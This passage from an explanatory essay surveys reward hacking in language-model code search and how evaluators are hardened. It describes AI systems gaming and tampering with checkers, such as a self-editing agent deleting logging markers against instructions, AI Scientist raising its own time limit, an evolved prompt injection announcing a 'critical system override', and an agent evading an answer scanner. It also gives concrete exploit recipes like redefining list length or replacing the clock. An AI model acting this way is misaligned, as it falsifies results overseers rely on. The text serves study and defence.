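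Sometimes a candidate's input reveals the answer. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) applied AlphaEvolve to a problem about smoothing the sharp points of geometric shapes. The standard approach repeats an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, mathematicians look for a rank, a value that keeps falling as the shape improves and can't fall forever. Bérczi asked AlphaEvolve for a formula that calculates such a rank from numerical features of the shape.

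In the first few runs, some formulas exploited features that tracked time, such as the number of extra pieces the operation had added so far. If each step adds one piece, the formula "100 minus the number of pieces" falls at every step of a 30-step test, whether or not the shape is getting simpler. It would reach zero after 100 steps and cannot be used to show whether the process ends. The neural networks that learned to predict poison from the order of the items had used a similar cue.

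Bérczi removed the signal, but a formula could still get a perfect score if the tests were weak. One formula had no violations on 71 test shapes, and Bérczi based a conjecture on it before finding a counterexample. This was overfitting rather than cheating, but the score looked the same in either case. A new formula then passed an enlarged set of 100 shapes that included counterexamples to the first formula.

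### Programs that change how the evaluator reads them

Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that asking a language model for code and then running it seems particularly prone to exploits. He gave no count, but he listed cases the team had seen.

Some programs returned the wrong type of value, such as complex numbers when the scoring code expected real ones. If the score rewards a small sum of squares, the programmer has no reason to check for a negative total, because squares of real numbers are never negative. But the square of the complex number 10*i* is −100. If the scoring code keeps only the real part of the result, as some numerical libraries do after a warning, the total has no lower limit. In Feldt's aircraft simulator, a large braking force could likewise produce a perfect score because of how the computer stored the number.

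Other programs returned valid values that triggered a special case in the scoring, such as identical vectors. In the cap set problem, three points are on a line when their coordinates in each direction add up to a multiple of three. Three copies of one point also meet this condition, so a verifier might ignore repeated points when checking for lines. If it then counts every entry in the list, a program can submit one point a thousand times and score 1,000.

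FunSearch's programs also altered their inputs. Python passes a list to a function without copying it, so the function can change the original. For example, a program that has to pack items of different sizes into as few boxes as possible could set every size to zero and put everything into one box. If the evaluator checks the packing against the same list, the packing will pass.

In the most direct case of tampering, FunSearch produced code that found the correct answer in memory and replaced it with one that was easier to match. GenProg had similarly deleted its answer file. Novikov doesn't describe the code in detail, so it isn't clear whether the model wrote it to tamper with the answer or the search came across it by trial and error.

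AlphaEvolve doesn't let candidates edit the evaluation function, but this isn't enough to stop them from changing what it does. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One reported that a program had created its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant. A short constructed example in Python shows the effect:

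```python
class LongList(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1_000_000

def score(points):
    for a, b, c in combinations(points, 3):
        if on_a_line(a, b, c):
            return 0
    return len(points)
```

The candidate returns a `LongList` that contains two points. The scoring function checks whether any three points lie on a line, and with only two points the check passes. It then computes the list's length, which Python gets by running the candidate's code, and the score is 1,000,000. The scoring function is unchanged, but one of its lines now does something its programmer didn't intend. GenProg's PHP patches could have affected their own tests in a similar way, because the test script ran on the patched copy of PHP.

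Random edits would have been unlikely to produce `LongList`, because it takes several lines that are useless on their own. Redefining a length is ordinary code for a language model trained on large amounts of Python.

### Noise, missing replies and borrowed results

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training the same design twice gives slightly different results, because each training run starts from different random numbers. The researchers believe that much of the early progress in their AlphaEvolve search came from selecting designs that happened to get good random starts.

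The optimizer's curse predicts this. If 2,500 designs were equally good and their scores contained normally distributed noise, the top-scoring one would look about 3.5 standard deviations better than average. Training each design four times and averaging the results would halve that apparent advantage. Kramár and colleagues added repeated training runs to their evaluator.

At least some of the progress was real. The final design, retrained later, had a weighted error of 2.53% on separate test data, compared with 3.53% for the starting design. But the evolved designs improved less on the test data than they had in their scores during the search.

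In a second project, the same researchers used AlphaEvolve to write *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to do something its developers tried to prevent. Some early runs produced extremely long prompts that crashed the servers running the model, and the evaluator counted the missing replies as successes. GenProg's "always crash" patches had scored well in a similar way. Kramár and colleagues changed the rule so that a missing reply counted as a failure.

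Speed is especially easy to measure wrongly. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write *kernels*, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. Outsiders reran one reported as about 150 times as fast and found that it was about three times slower.

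Sakana then said in a statement that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the check for correct results in a number of cases. The company thanked the readers who had tested its kernels and said it had made the evaluation more robust.

Reused memory can defeat such a check without any deliberate search for the answer. Suppose the evaluator calculates the correct result and frees the memory that held it, and the kernel's output buffer happens to be allocated in the same block. If the kernel writes nothing, the block still holds the correct result, so the comparison succeeds and the measured time is close to zero. In GenProg, programs that did nothing also scored full marks once the answer file had been deleted.

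A later Sakana paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), reports that existing tests for such kernels had exploitable loopholes and covered too narrow a range of conditions. The task itself can also be flawed. The softmax function, for example, turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. If a task applies it to lists with only one number, the answer is always 1, and a kernel can fill its output with ones without reading the input. That kernel is correct and its speed is real, but the speed doesn't measure how well the system can write a softmax.

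### Agents that edit their own code

The AI Scientist, built by Sakana and two universities, uses language models to propose machine-learning studies, write and run the experiments, and produce a paper. Its developers limited each experiment to two hours. Dharna and colleagues report that when one ran out of time, the system tried to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. It could do this because the limit was in a file it was allowed to edit. Some of GenProg's candidates had also got around a time limit, in their case by sleeping.

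In another run, The AI Scientist added a command that made its script start a new copy of itself, and each copy started another until the program crashed. The developers describe both changes as attempts to run for longer, but the restart command looks more like an ordinary programming mistake, since a script that restarts itself forever never finishes its experiment. Selection doesn't explain either change, because at this stage the system was revising one program rather than choosing among many by score. Language models learn from code written by people, who often respond to a timeout by raising the limit.

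The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and her colleagues introduced in May 2025, does use selection. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system stores successive versions in an archive, scores each new one on programming tasks, and picks parents from the archive. The agent's success rate on one well-known set of tasks rose from 20% to 50%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to reduce a fault in which the agent's output falsely stated that it had used a tool, for example to run a set of tests. Their checker relied on markers that the agent's code put into its log around tool use. One version of the agent removed the code that wrote the markers, although the researchers had told the system not to change them. The checker then had nothing to flag and gave that version a perfect score.

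The empty list had passed GenProg's sorting test in the same way. Both checks counted the absence of any sign of a fault as success. The Darwin Gödel Machine's checker also relied on evidence from the agent under test. The exploit is evaluator tampering, even though the checker's code stayed the same, because the log helped determine the score.

### Language models inside the evaluator

Some qualities are hard to score with a formula, so researchers use a second language model to judge them. ACES, a system that generates Python puzzles, tries to cover every combination of ten programming skills. Each combination has its own bin, which makes 1,024 bins, including one for puzzles that require none of the skills. One model writes a puzzle and its solution, and another reads the code and lists the skills it requires, which determines the puzzle's bin.

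Dharna and colleagues describe a test in which the researchers started ACES with only three puzzles. The first model began to put comments at the top of its code that listed an impressive set of skills as necessary for solving the puzzle. The code underneath was often simple and unrelated to those skills. The second model copied its labels from the comments, so most of the archive's bins filled up and the archive looked more diverse than its puzzles were.

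The robot hand that hovered between the camera and an object had fooled human judges similarly, by producing the appearance they were looking for. In ACES, the judge had the evidence it needed, since the code was directly below the comment. The researchers solved the problem by giving the judge only the code.

Rainbow Teaming, a system that evolves jailbreaks, first used a fitness function based on a classifier's estimate of the probability that the target model's reply was unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, recalls that the search produced prompts so unusual that they confused the classifier as well as the target. The classifier labeled safe replies unsafe, and the system's archive filled with jailbreaks that didn't work.

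A language model can also be part of the simulated world. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify hidden mathematical functions. A correct guess earned 1,000 units. A program could pay 1 unit to learn the function's value at a point, or 10 to put a simple question to an "oracle", a language model that knew the function and had instructions not to reveal it. The researchers used a very cheap model as the oracle to keep costs down.

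At first the programs' questions were sensible, such as whether the function was periodic. Then the search found wordings that made the oracle include the formula in its answer. The best programs became those that got the formula fastest, as might be expected when a 10-unit question can earn 1,000. The StarCraft agents that handed their units to the built-in computer player had also scored well by getting another system to do the work. The researchers restricted the oracle to "yes" and "no", which stopped it from revealing the formula, but its answers were often wrong.

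Their last experiment, a logic puzzle, is harder to judge. Three doors hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110, and three guards answered questions. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third answered truthfully only if the question was about the prize behind the first door. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

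Picking a door at random earns $70 on average. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have earned $110 every time, but it scored only $83. The strategy relied on questions of the form "If I asked you whether this is true, would you say yes?", and the models playing the guards often answered these incorrectly. Wording the questions more clearly raised the score to $94.

The model that wrote the programs had identified the guards as the weak point, and it then proposed a *prompt injection*, text that overrides another model's instructions. The final program, which announced a critical system override and told the guard to answer truthfully from then on, scored a perfect $110.

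The evaluator had scored the earlier program too low, since its logic was already correct. But the final program relies on a fault in the simulated guards that makes them all tell the truth. Two plain questions are then enough to find the prize, so the program doesn't solve the original puzzle. The controller trained in a model of Doom similarly relied on movements that made fireballs fade away.

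## How often language-model search exploits its evaluator, and whether understanding the goal helps

The FunSearch and AlphaEvolve cases are mostly ones researchers happened to notice, so they can't show how often these searches go wrong. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which the ICLR machine-learning conference lists for 2026, gives a count from an experiment that scored every run in two ways. Four researchers at Weco AI, a company that builds coding agents, wrote it and then published a larger benchmark, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), whose appendix reprints the first study as a previous version of the work. The two studies share a method but use different tasks and measures, so SpecBench extends the first study but isn't an independent check on it.

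### Scoring every run twice

The agents in the first study worked much like AlphaEvolve, using a tree search to choose which candidates to edit next. Each run lasted 100 steps. The agents saw only a public score. The researchers also calculated a private score from a more demanding use of the program, but did not use it in the search.

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks:

- KernelBench asks for faster kernels for graphics processors. The researchers used 43 tasks. The public score was the kernel's speedup when it ran on its own, and the private score was the speed at which a whole neural network trained with the kernel built in.
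- ALE-Bench consists of programming-contest problems, such as scheduling and packing, that reward ever better approximate solutions. The researchers used 10 of them. The public score came from a limited set of test cases and the private score from the full hidden set.

A run counted as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one. For a kernel, that meant a public speedup above 1.0 with either a private speedup of 1.0 or less or a failure during training.

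With three language models, five versions of the agent and three repeats, each task had 45 runs. By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs were reward hacking. Four of the five versions included a self-critique step. The plain version gave these rates:

| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
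| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders, so there is no sign that one model is generally more honest than the others. The second column is weak evidence, because it covers only ten contest problems and its reported margins reach 19 percentage points.

The paper also reports that the problem grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100 on KernelBench. The abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, but the main text calls them the gap between success rates on the public and private scores. That gap equals the reward-hacking rate only if every kernel that speeds up training also looks faster when tested alone; otherwise, it understates the rate.

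The researchers suggest that early steps capture most of the real improvements and later ones increasingly select exploits. That may be right, but the rise in the reward-hacking rate doesn't establish it, because a run can count as reward hacking only if it has a public gain, and longer runs are more likely to have one. Suppose 33 of 100 tasks show a public gain after 10 steps, and 26 of those gains don't carry over. After 100 steps, 73 tasks show a gain, and 58 of those don't carry over. The reward-hacking rate has more than doubled, from 26% to 58%, although the share of public gains that don't carry over is about four-fifths at both points.

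### Misleading scores and deliberate exploits

When a score improves on the public tests but not on the private ones, the cause can be an exploit or ordinary overfitting. The ALE-Bench paper equates reward hacking with overfitting the public test cases. GenProg's patches for student programs overfitted in the same way.

Timing noise can produce the same pattern. Suppose all 100 kernels from a search are exactly as fast as the original. Each timing is equally likely to come out slightly high or slightly low, so the best of the 100 will almost certainly show a small public speedup. A fresh measurement during training will come out at or below 1.0 half the time, so half of these runs would count as reward hacking under the definition. The paper doesn't report how many of its cases had speedups this close to 1.0.

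The more serious exploits it lists include kernels that work only for a narrow set of input sizes and kernels that disable gradients, which a network needs to learn from its errors. A kernel without gradients can pass a test that checks only its output, but it is useless for training. Whether that counts as cheating depends on whether anyone had told the agent that the kernel was for training.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, compared hidden tests with human review. They gave three coding agents 145 hard contest problems, along with test files that the agents could read and edit, and kept up to ten tests per problem hidden. Based on their percentages, nine solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. The reviewers classed two as reward hacking, three as crude heuristics and four as legitimate attempts that missed an unusual case or ran too slowly. The hidden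 tests also missed some misconduct, including one case in which the agent had modified the test files but its solution passed the hidden tests.

Nine solutions are a small sample, and these agents weren't running a 100-step search. Still, counting public-private gaps is clearly different from counting deliberate exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which checks for specific exploits in tasks where agents use software tools, recorded none from Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the 84.0% rate on KernelBench. The two figures don't contradict each other, because both the tasks and the definitions differ.

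The 73.8% is therefore best read as how often a better public score was no evidence of a better program, not as a rate of evaluator tampering. The figure is still useful to anyone who plans to use the winning program.

### Programs that pass the tests one feature at a time

In SpecBench, agents write whole systems from a specification. The 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features. The measure is the difference between two pass rates:

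*gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate*

This is a number of percentage points for each program, so it can't be compared with the 73.8%, which is a share of runs.

Nearly all the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

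When Zhao and colleagues classified the failures, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap between visible and hidden test scores came from failures that didn't look like cheating. For example, one database passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and each part worked alone. A query that used all three failed because the grouping code couldn't access the columns that the join had added.

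Outside their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The compiler's developers had used a test suite of valid programs. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking too, but it seems better described as a missing requirement.

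The results were mixed when the agents were shown tests that combined features. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, while the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points. More tests help when an agent could have written the right program but had no reason to, but they can't give it an ability it lacks, as the GenProg reruns also showed.

### The case that knowledge makes exploits worse

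Unlike random mutation, a language model has information about what a program is for. Its training data includes a great deal about compilers, databases and cheating, and the prompt usually describes the task. Dharna and colleagues argue that language models still produce solutions nobody wants, and that foundation models (large models trained on broad data, including language models) can "supercharge" the old failures. Two of their cases involve games.

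The first is Motif, a method for training agents to play NetHack. A language model judged which game events looked like progress, and the researchers turned its judgements into a reward for exploring. One task was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Earlier methods had often failed. Motif's agent succeeded 40% of the time, but it did so without leaving the first level. It hunted down, killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees every monster as a different random monster each turn. The scoring code checked only whether an Oracle appeared next to the agent, so a hallucinated one counted.

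The agent only had to wait until a monster beside it looked like the Oracle. If the game picks from 400 kinds of monster each turn, a monster that stays next to the agent for 300 turns has a 53% chance of looking like the Oracle at least once. Earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had not found this exploit. Motif's developers speculated that the language model's judgments of progress had led the agent to explore more deeply and so encounter rarer game mechanics.

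The second case is Video PreTraining (VPT), an OpenAI project that trained a model to play Minecraft by imitating a huge collection of online videos, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The agent earned rewards for obtaining items such as a crafting table. It learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory before the game had filled in the ingredients. The item then appeared in the inventory and triggered the reward, but the agent hadn't made it and couldn't use it. Without a real crafting table, the agent couldn't make a pickaxe, so it got no further.

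A second version of the model, trained only on the first few minutes of human games, didn't adopt this exploit. People spend those minutes gathering wood and making simple tools, and the researchers think this version was better at those tasks. Real tools lead to more valuable items later, so a competent player loses more reward by phantom crafting than it gains, while an agent that rarely gets beyond the crafting table loses little.

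Neither case tests whether understanding the goal prevents exploits. Motif's language model evaluated events but did not choose actions, and VPT learned from videos of people playing. Motif is evidence that better exploration uncovers more exploits, which fits Pan and colleagues' earlier finding that stronger agents can abruptly start exploiting a flawed reward. The evidence from VPT is mixed, because each version had human knowledge but only one had enough practice at the intended route.

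AlphaEvolve is more directly relevant to the question because its language model reads the task description and writes the candidates. Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve and attribute the more ingenious exploits to the language model. A second language model reviewed each experiment for known loopholes before the run and caught many common ones, but exploits still often emerged during the search. The study does not report a rate of exploits or compare AlphaEvolve with random mutation on the same problems.

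### The case that stronger models exploit less

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write kernels. A correct kernel earned 0.3 points plus its speedup over the standard PyTorch version, and an incorrect one earned nothing. The first model they tried, a small one with 7 billion parameters, often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace, or wrapped its own attempt in code that ran the reference if the attempt failed.

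Under this rule, a copy that runs at the reference speed earns 1.3 points, while a genuine kernel at half that speed earns 0.8. The training method made the difference larger because it sampled 16 answers to each task and reinforced each according to how many standard deviations its score was above the group's average. If one answer is a copy and the other 15 fail, the copy is 3.9 standard deviations above average. If eight of the others are genuine kernels that also earn 1.3 points, the copy is only 0.9 above. The small model almost never wrote a correct kernel, so copying was the only behaviour that training could reinforce.

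The researchers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model to prevent this, but the exploits continued in a subtler form. On tasks that asked for several operations in one kernel, the larger model combined the trivial ones and left the computationally heavy ones, such as convolutions, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that called PyTorch's functions. They don't report how often either model exploited the score, so it's unclear whether the exploits became less frequent with the larger model.

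*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a similar pattern in machine-learning competitions. On hard tasks, rewards soon plateaued at a very low level, particularly for smaller models. A typical exploit was to shuffle the sample answer file and submit it.

EVILGENIE offers a cleaner comparison because it varies the problem and keeps the model the same. Nine of its problems had tests that rejected valid answers. One asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions, but its first test case accepted only 20250126 and 1, although any positive whole number could have replaced the first. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, hardcoded test answers in about 1 of the 145 clear problems and in 4 of these 9. The agent had the same knowledge in both groups, but an honest solution had little chance of passing the tests in the second. This also explains why stronger models can look better on a fixed benchmark,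 since they solve more of it properly. Gabor and colleagues warn that such models may still turn to exploits on harder tasks.

SpecBench has the same ambiguity. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, but a model that writes better databases will have a smaller gap even if it is no less likely to cheat.

More capable models don't always exploit their evaluators less. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several small models in an environment where they could override the program that checked their answers, and found that larger models and those specialized in coding were more prone to doing so. One coding model's exploit rate rose from 4% to 41% during training. These models already knew enough code to exploit the checker, and training rewarded them for doing it.

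Weco AI reported another drop in reward hacking in September 2026. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a system called AIDE² rewrote the code of a research agent, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own. Over eight days it accepted seven successive rewrites. The researchers then tested three agents from this lineage on kernel tasks not used in selection. The test covered 38 pairs, each made up of a kernel and a network to train with it. The reward-hacking rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the one from step 47 and 32% for the final one. The rate was also 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

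These rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 pairs. The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, although pairs that share a kernel aren't independent. The final agent leads the engineers' agent by only three pairs, which could easily be chance.

The definition of reward hacking had changed since the first study. A kernel now counted as reward hacking if it crashed in training, or if its speedup in isolation exceeded 1.02 and less than half of that speedup carried over to training. Depending on how the researchers calculated the share that carried over, a genuine kernel could be counted as reward hacking. For example, if an operation takes 10% of the training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 5% faster.

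The agent used the same language model throughout, Gemini 3 Flash, so the fall can't come from a model that knew more. The rewrites changed the code around the model. One added a reminder to every prompt that a private test would score the solution and that general approaches were better, which told the model more about the goal. Others changed how the agent searched and what it remembered. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which changes produced the fall. AIDE² also kept a rewrite only if it improved the agent's private scores, which put agents at a disadvantage if their gains on the public scores didn't carry over to the private ones. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had produced better public scores than the current agent.

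### Differences between current models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a tracker of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates across 25 scenarios, from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. These were agent tasks, not evolutionary searches that breed new candidates from the highest scorers.

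General ability can't easily explain such a wide range, since Gemini 3.8 Flash is a capable recent model. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says models often learn the habit in training, when they earn rewards for passing a check without doing the task. If so, two models that understand a task equally well can differ greatly in how often they exploit its evaluator.

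The rates also depend on the test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a similar benchmark called CheatBench in October. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, Opus 5.5 was again the most honest model, but it cheated 11% of the time, and the next best model cheated 39% of the time.

### Finding an exploit, recognizing it and keeping it

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a model can find an exploit, whether it recognizes the exploit as unintended, and whether selection keeps the exploit anyway.

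Knowledge helps models find exploits. Redefining the length of a list, for example, requires knowing Python. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured separately how well models could describe a flaw in their evaluator and how often they exploited one. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did little of either. Several base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.60 and 0.65 for describing flaws and exploited them 45% to 50% of the time. A version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions scored higher for describing flaws, at 0.82, but exploited them about as often as the base models did, at 48%.

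Recognizing an exploit as unintended requires knowing the rules, and experimenters don't always state them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary coding system, to decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space is limited. The evaluator didn't check that programs stayed within the limit, and the search exploited this in two ways. The model received a standard prompt to suggest improvements, which didn't mention that only a marked part of the program was open to change.

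Asking a model whether it is exploiting the score has had mixed results. In the self-critique versions of Weco's first study, the model sometimes reviewed the search history for signs of reward hacking, and its verdict was included in later prompts. On KernelBench, the reward-hacking rate was 78.5% without reviews. When each step had a 10%, 15% or 20% chance of triggering a review, the rate was 81.6%, 61.5% and 79.9% respectively. There is no obvious reason why only the 15% setting should help, so some of this variation is probably noise. Reviewing every new record lowered the KernelBench rate to 59.1% but raised the ALE-Bench rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

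Even a model that recognizes exploits and nearly always avoids them doesn't control which candidates survive. Suppose, for illustration, that it writes an exploit in 0.8% of its attempts, which is Gray Swan's lowest rate. A search of 100 attempts would then have a 55% chance of containing at least one exploit, and a search of 2,500 would contain about 20 on average. The evaluator then selects the exploit because it scores highest. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless.

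A careful model can slow that takeover. If it removes the exploit from most of the programs it revises, the exploit won't spread, just as an exploit can't spread if mutation breaks it in half its copies. But a search normally returns its highest-scoring program, so one surviving copy is enough for the search to return the exploit. In SpecBench, one run on the C compiler task produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later candidate in the same run looked up each test program in a 2,900-line table of stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it. The OpenEvolve search likewise ranked a legitimate program first at iteration 1,073 but later replaced it with an exploit, so the researchers reported the earlier program.

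Many exploits also contain nothing that a model could recognize as cheating. A model trying to meet the intended goal can still produce a program that benefits from a lucky timing, or a database whose features fail only in combination. Selection on the public score favours these programs just as it favours deliberate cheats.

A better model helps most when a legitimate solution can reach the maximum score. If a genuine compiler passes every visible test, a table of stored answers can't score higher. Scores for speed or size often have no maximum, or have one that the evaluator doesn't enforce. In the moving sofa problem, a faulty verifier would still score the impossible rectangle above a valid sofa, however good the model that designed the sofa.

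## Protecting the evaluator in language-model search

A verifier that checked the rectangle throughout its move would never score it above a valid sofa, however long the search ran. Researchers can build a verifier that strict for many mathematical problems, but usually not for speed or usefulness, where they rely on isolation, careful measurement and review.

### Exact arithmetic

In rational arithmetic, the computer stores each number as a fraction of two whole numbers and never rounds. This would have stopped AlphaEvolve from crowding the polygon's points together until the verifier could no longer tell their distances apart. If every point has fractional coordinates, the squared distance between two points is also a fraction:

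*(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²*

The verifier can compare two such fractions exactly, so distances of 1 and 1.000000000001 count as different.

The drawback is that some correct answers don't have fractional coordinates. No equilateral triangle has fractional coordinates at all three corners, so a candidate could never submit one. Some software can handle numbers like √3 exactly, but it is much slower. Problems that only require a minimum gap are easier. In a circle packing, for example, shrinking every circle by a billionth leaves room to round the coordinates to fractions.

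Interval arithmetic lets the verifier check conditions that must hold at infinitely many points. The verifier takes an interval of *x* values and calculates a range guaranteed to contain every value of *f* there. It rounds the bottom of the range down and the top up, so rounding can only widen the range. If the bottom is at least zero for every interval, *f* is never negative.

Take the function *f(x) = −sin²(πNx)*, which passed a check at the points *k/N* although it is negative everywhere else. On the stretch from 0 to 1/*N*, the verifier calculates:

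- π*Nx* runs from 0 to π.
- Its sine runs from 0 to 1, and so does the square of the sine.
- *f* therefore runs from −1 to 0.

The bottom of the range is negative, so the verifier withholds the score. If it then checks the smaller stretch from 1/(4*N*) to 3/(4*N*), it gets a range from −1 to −1/2, which proves that *f* is negative there. Replacing *N* with 2*N* got *f* past a finer grid, but it doesn't work here, because the stretches leave no gaps.

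Legitimate functions can also fail if the stretches are too long. The function *x² − x + 0.3* never falls below 0.05. But over the whole interval from 0 to 1, *x²* runs from 0 to 1 and −*x* from −1 to 0, so the calculated range is −0.7 to 1.3. This range is too wide because the calculation ignores that both terms contain the same *x*. With 25 equal stretches, the bottom of every range is above 0.01 and the function passes. A function of six variables with 25 stretches for each would need 244 million boxes.

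The verifier also has to do the interval calculation itself, for example from a list of coefficients that the candidate submits, because the candidate's code could return a false range.

### Formal proofs

Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, extends exact checking to anything that can be stated as a theorem. A small core program checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, regardless of how the proof was found or how long it is.

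The Understanding AI newsletter article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

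A person still has to read the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, even if Lean checks every line of the proof. The hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If the formal statement mistakenly covered only positive real numbers, where the zeta function has no zeros, it would be trivially true and Lean would accept a short proof of it. Similarly, GenProg's sorting test accepted an empty list because the list had no elements out of order.

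If candidates in an evolutionary search could write their own statements, selection would favour those that made such slips. The experimenter should therefore write the statement and prevent candidates from changing it. The evaluator should also list the axioms each proof uses, since a Lean file can declare its own conclusion as an axiom.

A correct theorem may still leave its practical consequences unclear. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The main result was a new quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. The proofs are machine-checked in Lean, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Lean could confirm the theorem, but people had to work out whether the algorithm breaks two US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging encryption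 keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that it doesn't.

### Keeping the score out of reach

A proof can establish that a program sorts correctly, but not how fast it runs on a particular chip. Benchmarks for GPU kernels usually report a speedup, the reference program's time divided by the candidate's. If the candidate runs in the same Python process as the reference program and the clock, it can interfere with either.

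*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on both halves of the speedup ratio. A candidate can replace Python's clock function with one that always returns zero, which makes the speedup infinite. In another case, an agent's code searched the computer's memory for the reference program and made it do pointless multiplications before every timed run, and the benchmark reported a speedup of 93,862.

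Isolation means running the candidate in its own process or on its own machine, and keeping the scoring code, reference answers and clock elsewhere. Only plain data should pass between the candidate and the evaluator. The `LongList` exploit, for example, fails if the candidate's process writes its points to a text file and the evaluator reads them into an ordinary list, which has a length of two. Isolation would also have protected the answer file that GenProg's patch deleted.

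*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used isolation in a test of how well nine language models could improve an agent by rewriting the code around it. Each model had up to 20 rounds and could see 160 practice tasks with their answers, which it needed to work out why the agent was failing. The agent ran from a read-only copy of the code, in a fresh workspace, on tasks with the answers removed. The scoring code stayed on the host machine. Once a model had finished, the researchers froze its last version of the code and ran the agent on 448 other tasks, whose results the model never saw.

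The best model raised the agent's score on the 448 tasks from 29.7 to 46.3, so its improvements weren't limited to the practice tasks. Huang and colleagues didn't run the experiment without isolation, so it isn't clear how many exploits the isolation prevented.

Huang and colleagues couldn't prevent agents from looking up answers online, because many of the tasks required web searches. Such lookups can raise scores. The US standards agency NIST reports that performance fell by about 15% when the company Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks. Huang and colleagues scanned the material that agents retrieved for benchmark answers and gave confirmed cases a score of zero. One model, MiniMax M3, evaded the scanner, which the researchers discovered by having another AI system read the complete logs of every run.

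### Measuring speed

An isolated evaluator can still time the wrong thing. A graphics processor runs alongside the main program, which sends it jobs and continues without waiting for them to finish. The jobs wait in queues called streams, and a timer that measures only one stream misses work in the others.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a set of 235 kernel problems from Nvidia, sort the exploits they saw into three families:

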